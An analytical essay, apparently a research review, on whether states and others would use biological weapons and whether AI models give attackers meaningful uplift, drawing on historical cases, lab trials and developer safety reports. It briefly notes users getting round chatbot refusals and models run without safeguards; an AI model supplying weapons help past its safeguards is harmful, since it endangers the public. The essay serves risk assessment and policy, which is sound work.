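A contagious weapon can spread back to the country that released it. This risk is probably the strongest restraint on a deliberate pandemic, because it works even if nobody identifies the attacker. Yassif and colleagues argue that states generally have rational political, economic and military goals that a global catastrophe would not serve. The risk of spread doesn't apply to anthrax or toxins, which don't pass from person to person, and it is a weak restraint on using a disease of crops or livestock that the attacker's country doesn't farm.

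A government might think a secret vaccine would protect its people. Suppose each person infected with a new disease passes it to five others in a population with no immunity. If the government vaccinates everyone and the vaccine fully protects 95 percent of them, each case infects only 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 others, and any outbreak soon dies out. If the vaccine protects only 70 percent, each case infects 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 others, and the outbreak grows. In a country of 100 million people, a standard epidemic model predicts about 17 million infections.

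The government would have trouble finding out which figure was right. Montague's point about testing applies here too, since nobody can measure how well a vaccine protects a real population against a new contagious agent without exposing people to it. Vaccinating an entire country against a disease that no one else fears would also alert foreign intelligence services, making the attack harder to deny. An attacker could vaccinate only its soldiers and leaders, but then it would have to accept a very large number of civilian deaths at home.

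Blowback deters a government only if the government foresees it. Yassif and colleagues warn that an attack meant for a limited target could spread much further than planned. A state that would never start a pandemic on purpose might start one by misjudging how far a smaller attack would spread, and an AI system that gave confident but wrong predictions of the spread could make that mistake more likely.

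### Treaties and easier ways to fight

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of biological weapons in war, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, making and keeping them. The convention had 186 parties at the end of 2024. Such a norm can restrain a government if its leaders care about their reputation, its officials and scientists might refuse to take part, or other states would punish a violation. It can also keep biological weapons out of ordinary military training, so commanders have no plans to use them when a war begins.

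But the convention has no system for checking that its members comply. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* argues that the lack of one weakens both deterrence and detection. It calls AI monitoring promising but warns that attackers could adapt the same algorithms to defeat the checks. Yassif and colleagues are unsure whether full verification is possible, because much of the equipment and research needed for weapons is also used in medicine. In 2023 they put the convention's budget at $1.5 million a year and its permanent staff at three.

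Members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange information about their laboratories every year, but only about three in five took part in 2024. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute describes the norm against biological weapons as strong. It also reports that procedural deadlock stopped a working group on strengthening the convention from adopting its final report in 2025. CBW Events, which tracks these negotiations, listed compliance and verification among the group's topics for a further session in August 2026.

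States may also hold back because biological weapons are poor military tools. They act slowly, depend on the weather and are hard to confine to the enemy. A state with missiles, aircraft and a large army usually has better options, which is why Montague set states aside. The argument is weaker for a poor state that wants to deter a stronger enemy. Yassif and colleagues note that such a state might see biological weapons as cheaper and easier to get than nuclear ones.

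A ban and low military value can do little to prevent a weapon's use. Erath (2026) writes in *Time To Fund the OPCW* that chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993, although a treaty bans them and they are generally thought to have little military use. Arms Control Today reported a US finding that Russia had repeatedly used riot control agents as a method of warfare in Ukraine, which violates the Chemical Weapons Convention. However, these weapons can't start an epidemic, so an army that uses them puts its own population at much less risk than if it used a contagious pathogen.

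### Japan, the Soviet Union and Rhodesia

Japan's biological attacks on China show what can happen when several restraints are missing. Unit 731, a Japanese army unit in occupied Manchuria, bred plague-infected fleas. From 1940, Japanese aircraft dropped them on Chinese cities, including Ningbo and Changde. Plague broke out in both, and about a hundred people died in Ningbo. Estimates of the total deaths from Japan's biological attacks vary widely, partly because the army destroyed records and disease was already common in wartime China.

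China had no comparable weapon to retaliate with. Japan had signed the Geneva Protocol but not ratified it. Chinese doctors soon suspected that the outbreaks were deliberate, but identifying the attacker led to little punishment. After the war, the United States gave the unit's leaders immunity in return for their research data. The Soviet Union convicted 12 Japanese servicemen in Khabarovsk in 1949.

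The attacks also harmed Japan's own army. In 1942 Japanese units spread cholera and other diseases during a campaign in Zhejiang and Jiangxi, and their own troops then moved through the contaminated area. Sheldon Harris's history *Factories of Death* (1994) cites a prisoner's account of more than 10,000 Japanese casualties and about 1,700 deaths. The evidence for these figures is weak, but the episode suggests that commanders may not recognise the danger to their own side.

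The Soviet Union faced a much stronger opponent and behaved differently. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention while expanding a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the Soviets had prepared smallpox and plague for use against American cities. Historians treat some of his claims with caution, but other evidence confirms that the programme worked on contagious agents. Manheim and Lewis describe a 1971 test of an enhanced smallpox strain on an island in the Aral Sea, and the institute at Zagorsk, near Moscow, studied viruses for use as weapons.

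Neither the treaty nor the risk of blowback stopped the Soviet Union from developing weapons that could have spread around the world. There is no confirmed evidence that Soviet leaders used contagious weapons in war, which is consistent with deterrence, but they may never have had a reason to use them. Many Soviet officials believed that the United States was cheating too. Yassif and colleagues list such suspicions among the causes of arms races, along with bureaucracies that keep a programme going even when political leaders have not made it a goal.

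The main suspected case of state use since the convention took effect is Rhodesia, where a white-minority government was fighting for survival in the 1970s. Manheim and Lewis list an anthrax outbreak there that infected thousands of people and killed at least 82. Researchers still dispute its cause, but recent analyses of how the disease spread strongly suggest it was not natural. The government also reportedly put cholera into rivers at least twice. As in China, the victims could not retaliate with biological weapons.

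Manheim and Lewis worry that other states facing an existential crisis might make the same choice. They took some comfort from a decline in wars and insurgencies, but that trend has since reversed. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since the data began in 1946.

### Suspected programmes today

In its April report on arms control compliance, the US State Department (2025) concluded that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes. It said that Russia had absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and was still renovating the former Zagorsk institute in 2024. It judged that North Korea could produce bacteria, viruses and toxins for military purposes and genetically alter organisms, and could probably deliver these agents covertly with devices such as sprayers and poison pens.

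The State Department reached weaker conclusions about Iran and China. It assessed that Iran had not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes, but did not know whether Iran's leaders had ordered officials to keep that option open. It said China had a programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, but it lacked the information to judge whether China had eliminated that programme. It also thought China could probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work with possible weapons applications.

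The public version of the report gives little of the evidence behind these conclusions, and US claims about Iraq's biological weapons before the 2003 invasion proved false. The report's definition of a programme covers any effort approved by a country's leaders to develop or keep biological agents for potential use as a weapon, so a state can have a programme with no plan to attack. Even if all the findings are correct, they don't show how often a government would be willing to cause mass death.

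The clearest recent cases of state use are assassinations. According to the Atlantic Council's *Promote the antidote*, European governments confirmed in February 2026 that a toxin from a South American frog had killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The paper treats the killing as state-sponsored. Such an attack has a single target and poses almost no danger to the attacker's own population. Responses to Russia's chemical and biological weapons activities have included US sanctions, which are much less severe than military retaliation.

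Deterrence therefore seems to discourage the largest attacks while still allowing small ones, because retaliation and blowback both grow with the number of deaths. So a state's willingness to poison one opponent should not count as evidence that it would accept a million deaths, though it does show that the legal ban alone doesn't stop some governments.

Yassif and colleagues recommend different policies for states and non-state actors for these reasons. They would deny small attackers the materials, equipment and expertise they need, but doubt that this could work against a state with trained staff and money. They would instead try to dissuade states by increasing openness, improving attribution and making punishment certain. In the model above, those measures raise q and r and reduce the suspicions that can make an attack or a weapons programme look attractive.

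### Accidents and theft

An accident involves no decision to attack, so the threat of retaliation can't prevent it directly. In 1979, workers at a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk removed a filter to clean it, and because of a miscommunication, production continued without it. Anthrax escaped and killed people living and working downwind. Manheim and Lewis put the toll at more than 100, but a 1994 investigation by Matthew Meselson and colleagues documented at least 66 deaths. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

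The 1971 smallpox test was potentially far worse because smallpox is contagious. The virus reached a nearby ship, and people infected on board carried it ashore. To stop the outbreak, the authorities quarantined thousands of people, halted traffic into and out of a city and vaccinated more than 50,000.

Manheim and Lewis listed 71 incidents from 1975 to 2016 in which people mishandled or deliberately used highly dangerous pathogens. Sorting their entries by type gives the following counts.

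| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Deliberate use by states | 2 |
| Human testing by state weapons programmes | 2 |
| Accidents in state weapons programmes | 2 |
| Attacks by non-state actors | 2 |
| Other incidents, mostly accidents in research and biodefence laboratories | 63 |

The list includes two accidents in weapons programmes, and only the one at Sverdlovsk is well documented. The other is an alleged release in southern Russia in 1999. The cases of deliberate use and human testing also rest on allegations. The non-state attacks on the list are Aum Shinrikyo's failed anthrax release and the anthrax letters of 2001.

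The small number of known weapons accidents is weak evidence of safety, because governments hide illegal programmes. In ordinary laboratories, American freedom-of-information requests have exposed many mishaps. Manheim and Lewis cite a study of medical records from the US biological weapons programme that found 423 infections among staff between 1943 and 1969, or about 16 a year. They suggest that the risk today is proportional to the number and size of existing programmes, but nobody outside those programmes knows how many there are or how large they are.

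A state weapons programme could cause deaths by accident even if its government would never order an attack. If a large programme working on contagious agents has one accidental release into the community every ten years, one release in a thousand starts a pandemic, and that pandemic kills 5 million people, the programme causes 0.1 × 0.001 × 5,000,000 = 500 expected deaths a year. These inputs are invented, and modern laboratories are almost certainly safer than Soviet ones. Accidental deaths would not count as misuse, but they belong in any estimate of the harm from state weapons programmes.

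Deterrence can still help indirectly by discouraging states from running such programmes at all. Yassif and colleagues want governments to expect exposure after an accidental release as well as after an attack. Secrecy may also increase the harm from an accident, because a government that fears exposure has a reason to mislead doctors and foreign health officials.

Theft and unauthorised release are deliberate, so they count as misuse, but an insider is responsible, not the state. Threatening to bomb a country does little to deter one of its scientists from stealing a sample. Manheim and Lewis note that the 2001 letters contained anthrax from a government laboratory and caused the only recorded bioterrorism deaths in the period they cover. They suggest that biodefence research may create more danger of bioterrorism than it prevents. One case with five deaths can't establish that, and their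 comparison leaves out the value of vaccines and better detection. But the case does mean that an estimate of the risk from individuals depends partly on how many people governments train and employ to handle dangerous agents.

### Would a state arm others?

A state might try to avoid retaliation by giving a weapon to a terrorist group. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that giving away a nuclear weapon makes sense only if the state expects to stay anonymous, and that it would almost certainly be identified.

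Lieber and Press looked at a decade of terrorist attacks and found that deadlier ones were more likely to be traced. Investigators identified the perpetrators of about three-quarters of the attacks that killed 100 or more people. For attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or the territory of a major ally, they identified the perpetrators in 36 of 37 cases. Once investigators know which group carried out an attack, finding its sponsor should be fairly easy, because few states sponsor terrorism and most sponsored groups have only one or a few backers. Hardly any of those backers have nuclear weapons or enough material to build them.

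The argument fits biological weapons less well. A nuclear explosion is unmistakably an attack, whereas investigators would first have to establish that an epidemic was deliberate. Many more states and laboratories have dangerous pathogens than have nuclear material, so investigators who identified the group might still not know who supplied it. A group that wanted everyone to die might not want to claim responsibility, and the disease could spread across several borders before anyone noticed it.

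Attribution in such a case takes several steps, all of which must succeed to expose the sponsor. In an invented example, a nuclear attack is certain to be recognised as an attack, and investigators have a 97 percent chance of identifying the group and then a 90 percent chance of identifying its sponsor. The sponsor's chance of exposure is about 87 percent. If the corresponding chances for a biological attack are 60, 75 and 70 percent, the sponsor's chance of exposure is about 32 percent. A state that would lose everything if exposed might still find 32 percent far too high, but the threatened punishment would have to be much more severe to deter it equally well.

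A state would also have reasons not to give a terrorist group a contagious weapon even if the attack couldn't be traced to it. The state would lose control over the target and timing, its own people could catch the disease, and the group might turn against it. These reasons are probably stronger for a contagious weapon than for a nuclear one, since a nuclear explosion does its damage in one place. There is no publicly confirmed case of a state giving a terrorist group a biological weapon.

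States do give groups weapons when they could survive being blamed for how those weapons are used. Libya armed the Irish Republican Army, and Kempkey and colleagues describe Iran's network of allied forces as the result of four decades of training, equipment and money. They suggest that AI might let another state build such a network faster by automating much of the communication and logistics. They are less certain of this than of their other ideas, because no one has yet shown that AI makes new kinds of cooperation between groups possible.

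A state's help would be harder to trace if it supplied AI rather than a weapon. The state could give a group a copy of a model without safeguards, or publish the model for anyone to download, and a later attack would leave no material that could be traced to the state. If thousands of people had the same model, even proof that the attackers had used it would do little to show where they got it. But advice from a model is less useful than a finished weapon, so the state would reduce its risk of punishment while making the attack much less likely to succeed.

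A state can also lose control of weapons it never meant to share. Kempkey and colleagues quote a National Academies report concluding that nuclear terrorism would require a state's complicity, a failure of its controls or the failure of the state itself. Deterrence affects only complicity. The same distinction applies to biological programmes, though a small sample of a living agent can be grown into a larger supply.

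### Skills that spread from wars

Governments can make groups more capable without giving them weapons of mass destruction. Kempkey and colleagues examined how wars that don't pit great powers directly against each other affect catastrophic terrorism. They considered skills brought back from war zones, AI-assisted attack planning, and AI-enabled coordination between groups. For each, they judged whether the number of attempts, the success rate and the severity of attacks would rise.

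In the table, the rating before each arrow is for the near term, and the rating after it is for a future with more advanced AI.

| Route | Attempts | Success rate | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills from war zones | Unlikely → unlikely | Likely → highly likely | Unlikely → realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI-assisted planning | Realistic possibility → likely | Realistic possibility → likely | Unlikely → realistic possibility | Moderate |
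| AI-enabled coordination | Unlikely → realistic possibility | Unlikely → realistic possibility | Unlikely → realistic possibility | Low |

The terms come from a scale used in British intelligence work, on which "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35 percent, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50, "likely" 55 to 75 and "highly likely" 80 to 90. They describe only how probable an increase is, so a "highly likely" rise in the success rate could be tiny. The ratings assume that armed groups will get access to sufficiently capable AI systems.

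The highest rating is for war-zone skills and the success of attacks. Manuals and chatbots can describe a method, but fighters learn in combat how to use equipment under pressure and get around an enemy's defences. Members of Latin American drug cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn drone warfare. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, but the reported infiltration came later, so it can't have caused this rise. Ukraine also reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 operators to the Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which had been making its own drones since 2019. According to the same reporting, the aid played only a modest role.

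Kempkey and colleagues also cite a study of Western jihadists who went to fight abroad. At most one in nine returned to take part in a plot at home, but those plots were more likely to kill. War zones therefore seem to make a few people more dangerous without making many more people want to attack. Some groups also depend on local people for recruits and money, which gives them a reason to avoid indiscriminate killing.

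From this evidence, Kempkey and colleagues conclude that more wars of this kind would probably raise the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. An increase is plausible, but the skills they document are conventional, and knowing how to fly an armed drone does little to help a group grow a pathogen. Some analysts have warned that fighters could learn to use drones to spread chemical or biological agents, which would link these skills more directly to mass death. A group would still need to have the agent first, and the cases Kempkey and colleagues describe give no evidence that wars are now spreading the ability to make or acquire one.

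## Has AI given any class a real advantage in biological or chemical weapons?

AI might spread the ability to make biological weapons, which wars and state sponsors don't seem to be doing. Researchers use the word "uplift" for the extra chance of success, or extra harm, that an attacker gets from an AI system. They can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they measure uplift indirectly, using methods such as laboratory work with harmless organisms, exam questions and written plans. Most published experiments involve novices, a few small ones involve scientists, and none involves a state weapons programme.

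### Novices in the laboratory

The largest trial in a physical laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the newest large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

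Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, which together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Participants received a goal for each task and a list of supplies, some irrelevant, and had to work out the methods. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI also made no statistically significant difference to any single task, though it came close on growing living cells, where 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 percent of the internet group. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates for that task were 80 and 63 percent, a significant difference. The AI group also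 finished it about six days sooner, and across all the tasks it was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, but it may not have helped at all, and it very probably didn't triple the success rate.

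The estimate of 1.42 happens to be close to the 37 percent gain per step that would account for GovAI's figure for epidemics caused by lone attackers, but multiplying it along a whole chain would be a mistake. Over six independent steps, it compounds to about 8, while the two ends of its range compound to 0.16 and 320, which covers nearly every position in the debate. Hong and colleagues' own estimate for the three central tasks together is only 1.32, less than half of the 1.42^3 ≈ 2.9 that independent steps would give. This is probably because people who could finish the hardest task could mostly manage the easier ones anyway, so help with the easier ones produced few extra complete successes.

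The trial was also too small to rule out a substantial effect on the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent, but the work proved much harder. With so few successes, a trial of this size would miss a rise from 6.6 to about 12 percent nearly two times in three, and a rise to about 17.5 percent roughly one time in four. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, similarly concludes that a large effect is unlikely, but that one or two lucky participants could swing the result and a precise figure would need a bigger sample.

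Hong and colleagues also gave both groups an equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work, and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into a single project. A real novice would have to manage all of that alone, so the 6 percent figure does not estimate how many novices could make a virus at home. We also do not know whether AI would help with the parts that the trial left out.

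### Novices on paper

Experiments on written work have found larger effects. In an early one by Anthropic, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Some groups had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial by six other developers, although OpenAI had run the 100-person planning study that Walsh reanalysed.

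*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. The paper's own study was much larger. The team, mostly from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices computer-based questions and problems from eight tests of biological knowledge and skill. The longest test allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent range 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI used models of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

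Novices with AI did better than experts without it on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have been less than the novices had. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting as much from the models as they could have. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

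The multiple sounds more impressive than the underlying scores. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that accuracy rose from about 5 to 17 percent, so novices with AI still got roughly five answers in six wrong. Those figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the published 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks. The sample of 57 also provides less evidence than its size suggests. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice tests, and the other 47 typically did a single long task each.

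### How both results can be right

Differences in time and practice can explain why AI gave novices a fourfold gain on written questions but almost none in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues measured what novices could answer in a few hours. People in the laboratory trial had eight weeks, unlimited attempts and their own failures to learn from, so the internet group had time to find much of what a chatbot could have told them on the first day. The written result therefore doesn't show that AI quadruples the chance of passing a step in the risk chain, a change that should quadruple the chance of completing all of them.

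In an invented example, 70 percent of novices with only the internet eventually find a workable procedure, AI raises this to 90 percent, and one in ten of those who find one can carry it out. The overall success rate then rises from 7 to 9 percent. A trial of 153 people would be far too small to detect this difference, even if AI had made the novices four times as accurate in the first week.

Practical skill is also part of the explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a tool. Two in five people in the AI group never sent a model a picture of their work. But those who used the models more, or sent more pictures, were no more likely to succeed with the cells, so lack of use can't fully explain the result. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models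 as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

The models were also often wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at a task in which people had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The choice takes no manual skill, and a computer can make it. Hong and colleagues had recorded that, of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials, 56 ordered the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, so hands-on work appeared to be the obstacle.

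However, many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 others, who could have succeeded, 12 did. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41 percent, about twice the rate based on the original count, because some failures that looked like a lack of skill were due to bad advice.

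### Scientists with AI

A trained person already has the basic laboratory skills that the novices lacked, and is more likely to notice when a model is wrong. The main evidence comes from tests that Anthropic reported in June 2026 in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5. Most of the tests with human participants used an early version of the model without safeguards.

In one trial, seven chemists with doctorates worked on a novel chemical agent with the model's help, and three others had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet-only group, but the comparison is hard to evaluate with only three people in that group. Participants mostly rated the help as moderate. Their plans looked plausible on paper but relied on untested physics, and the model couldn't solve the problems of producing an agent at scale. It made arithmetic errors and presented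 invented figures as confidently as sourced ones, so users could only tell them apart by redoing the calculation, which a chemist can do but a novice mostly can't. Anthropic found that the model helped people more when they had more expertise.

Earlier AI systems had shown that computers can propose chemical weapons. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that a drug-discovery system, run in reverse, produced 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. Such a list is little use to anyone who can't make the molecules, so it too would mainly help trained chemists.

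Anthropic considers a biology exercise its strongest single piece of evidence that AI can replace rare expertise. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with a language model specialist for 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Three were generalists, and the other three worked with teams that included plant disease specialists, two of them world leaders in the subject. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Independent graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

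That result is weaker than it first appears, because two generalist teams would have taken the top two places one time in five even if all six teams had been equally good. Anthropic claims only that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but no teams worked without AI, so we don't know whether the specialists would have had an advantage on this task. The graders also estimated the time saved rather than measuring it. The exercise does give good reason to think that AI greatly speeds up writing a scientific plan, but nobody tested whether the plans would work.

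Specialists have used AI to design viruses that work in the laboratory. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, announced in August 2026 that 16 of their AI-composed genomes became viruses that infected and killed bacteria. These viruses do not attack people, and the researchers had expertise and facilities that few attackers could match.

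Some trained people have also tried to use chatbots for dangerous work outside research studies. Anthropic disclosed five such cases in September 2026. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* reports that all the users were researchers outside the United States and that the company closed their accounts. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, citing The Guardian, adds that some found ways around the restrictions after Claude refused their first requests. One case involved bird flu experiments. Legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics, so these users may have meant no harm.

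Digi24 also describes an alleged plot in India, where police suspected a doctor and others of using chatbots and AI search tools to learn how to produce the toxin ricin. It isn't clear that the answers helped them. Such cases fit Carus's catalogue, where people with scientific or medical training got much further than people without it. We can't tell from them how many amateurs ask similar questions, because companies publish only some of what they find.

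### Well-resourced teams and states

For Mythos 5, Anthropic considered known and novel weapons separately. For known weapons, it asked whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use something with catastrophic potential. Anthropic found this hard to answer with full confidence, so as a precaution it restricts the model as if the answer were yes. This doesn't mean that anyone has seen such people succeed.

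For novel weapons, Anthropic assessed whether the model could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. It concluded that the model couldn't, because it was weak at original ideas and recovered poorly from serious errors, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic also expected the model to speed up the work of well-resourced expert teams on novel biological weapons and to "materially increase their chances of success". Its most definite statement about the model's help therefore concerns highly capable actors, although its safeguards for known weapons are largely aimed at weaker ones.

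The closest thing to a test of a capable group involved five teams, each with a biologist with a doctorate, a specialist in operations and an experienced user of language models. Each team planned a biological attack with catastrophic potential. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, with the least help on obtaining and producing an agent. Anthropic found at least one critical gap in every plan. The teams were small and had little time, so they resemble a conspiracy in its first weeks far more than an established weapons programme.

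Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. A Deloitte panel agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5 was more capable than its predecessor, and outside experts graded several of the exercises. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, checked Anthropic's conclusions about autonomous research but not those about weapons. All this testing was part of Anthropic's own process, and the public sees the results through Anthropic's report. In September 2026 the company judged that Mythos 5.1 also could not replace world-leading specialists, but it disclosed no independent assessment of that model's chemical and biological risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes extra biology safeguards on the version for general use.

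There is even less evidence about states. James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that in February Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. This reflects the limits of the tests and doesn't show that states had benefited. Anthropic also thinks that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of stealing Mythos 5 without its safeguards, though the company doesn't believe that states are making this a priority.

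### The case that AI has helped nobody yet

The fullest argument for doubt, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) by the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, predates modern chatbots. It examines why biological weapons programmes with money, materials and qualified scientists so often disappointed the governments that funded them. She attributes much of this to the difficulty of acquiring and keeping tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain through experience and find hard to write down. Teams hold much of this knowledge collectively, and a programme loses it when people leave, managers interfere or secrecy keeps colleagues from talking. In her account, a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan needed years to reproduce an anthrax process that another Soviet facility already used, even with that facility's documents and some of its staff.

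If she is right, a chatbot mainly supplies more written instructions, which were never what any class of attacker lacked most. A novice lacks hands-on practice. A small group lacks the shared experience that comes from years of working together, as Aum Shinrikyo did despite its trained virologist. A state can hire experienced people, but the secrecy that an illegal programme needs makes it harder for them to learn from each other.

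Sceptics have a second reason for doubt, because the tests measure answers and plans rather than laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which the best model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of practical troubleshooting. Yet models of roughly that generation gave novices very little help in a real laboratory. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the same test, against 0.22 for experts, but this wider lead may not translate into laboratory success either. Anthropic says that it could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work, and that AI tends to do less well in real settings than on well-defined tests.

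Many specialists share at least some of these doubts. The experts in Lianhe Zaobao's article, which draws on Australian reporting from October 2026, agree that AI can't yet let ordinary people easily make biological weapons. The work still takes professional skill and tens of thousands of dollars' worth of equipment and materials. MIT Technology Review reports that quite a few scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI system acting by itself has ever started a biological weapons project. There is also no publicly confirmed mass-casualty attack with a biological or chemical weapon in which AI was decisive.

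### How much does tacit knowledge protect?

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They and colleagues at SecureBio estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure reliably and spot common failures takes weeks to months, learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They believe that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which hundreds of thousands of people use in their work or studies. American universities alone awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022.

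Hong and colleagues' trial partly supports them. Specialists had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded. But only about 6 percent of both groups completed all three central tasks, and they worked in a laboratory that someone else had equipped. Most of the students Jia and colleagues count also had teachers. Jia and colleagues can't publicly demonstrate their most important premise, that basic skills are enough for a dangerous result, without publishing a method, so readers have to take it largely on trust.

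In a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey point to people who did difficult technical work without formal training, such as Anders Breivik, who made the explosives for his 2011 attack in Norway. They also argue that much of the knowledge biologists call tacit can be put into words, and judge that three models from 2024 could accurately guide a user through recovering a known virus from synthetic DNA. If they are right, safety tests that assume tacit knowledge is a large barrier have underestimated the danger.

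A sceptic can accept Breivik's example and still doubt that it applies to biological weapons. An explosive doesn't have to be kept alive while its maker works on it, and one success doesn't show how many other people tried and failed. Brent and McKelvey judged three models' instructions to be accurate, but they didn't watch novices follow them. Hong and colleagues did, using later models, and saw little improvement in the final results. An attack also involves more than making an agent in a laboratory.

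After these exchanges, the tacit-knowledge argument is weaker for simple laboratory work than its supporters often assume, but still strong for complicated projects. The dispute has hardly dealt with the organisational part of Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. No experiment has followed a team that used AI for a year or more, so we don't know whether AI could preserve knowledge when people leave, or do enough of the work for a project to need fewer people. Either would help groups and states with the problems she describes.

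### Does the doubt apply equally to every class?

The case that AI gives an advantage is strongest for trained people. They already have the hands-on skills and can catch a model's mistakes, and every exercise with them has found some benefit, although only on paper. Digi24 reports that Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, told The Guardian that AI amplifies such researchers' existing expertise rather than removing the need for it. Digi24 also reports that experts regard organisations with the necessary resources as the more immediate risk.

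A controlled laboratory experiment found that AI had at most a modest effect on what novices could do, so there is good reason to doubt that mid-2025 models gave them a real advantage. There is almost no evidence about states. A government with experienced weapons scientists might gain little from a chatbot, or it might save years on a new design. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, says in the Hindustan Times article that nobody knows which actor will try to exploit AI's biological capabilities first. Given the record on finished weapons, it is reasonable to claim that AI has not yet meaningfully helped anyone, but controlled experiments have tested that claim only for novices.

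### From mid-2025 models to those of late 2026

A weak result with mid-2025 models puts a rough upper limit on how much those models helped those novices in eight weeks. Whether that limit applies to newer models depends on why the earlier ones failed to help. A better chatbot could change the result a lot if the obstacle was wrong advice, but would change little if it was manual skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. If all 60 people who ordered materials for the DNA task had used the right pieces and method, and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have finished the task, or 32 percent instead of 16. This is an upper estimate, since those who got the design right were probably more skilled than the others.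 It also covers only one of the three central tasks, and correct advice on that task would not help someone who failed at another.

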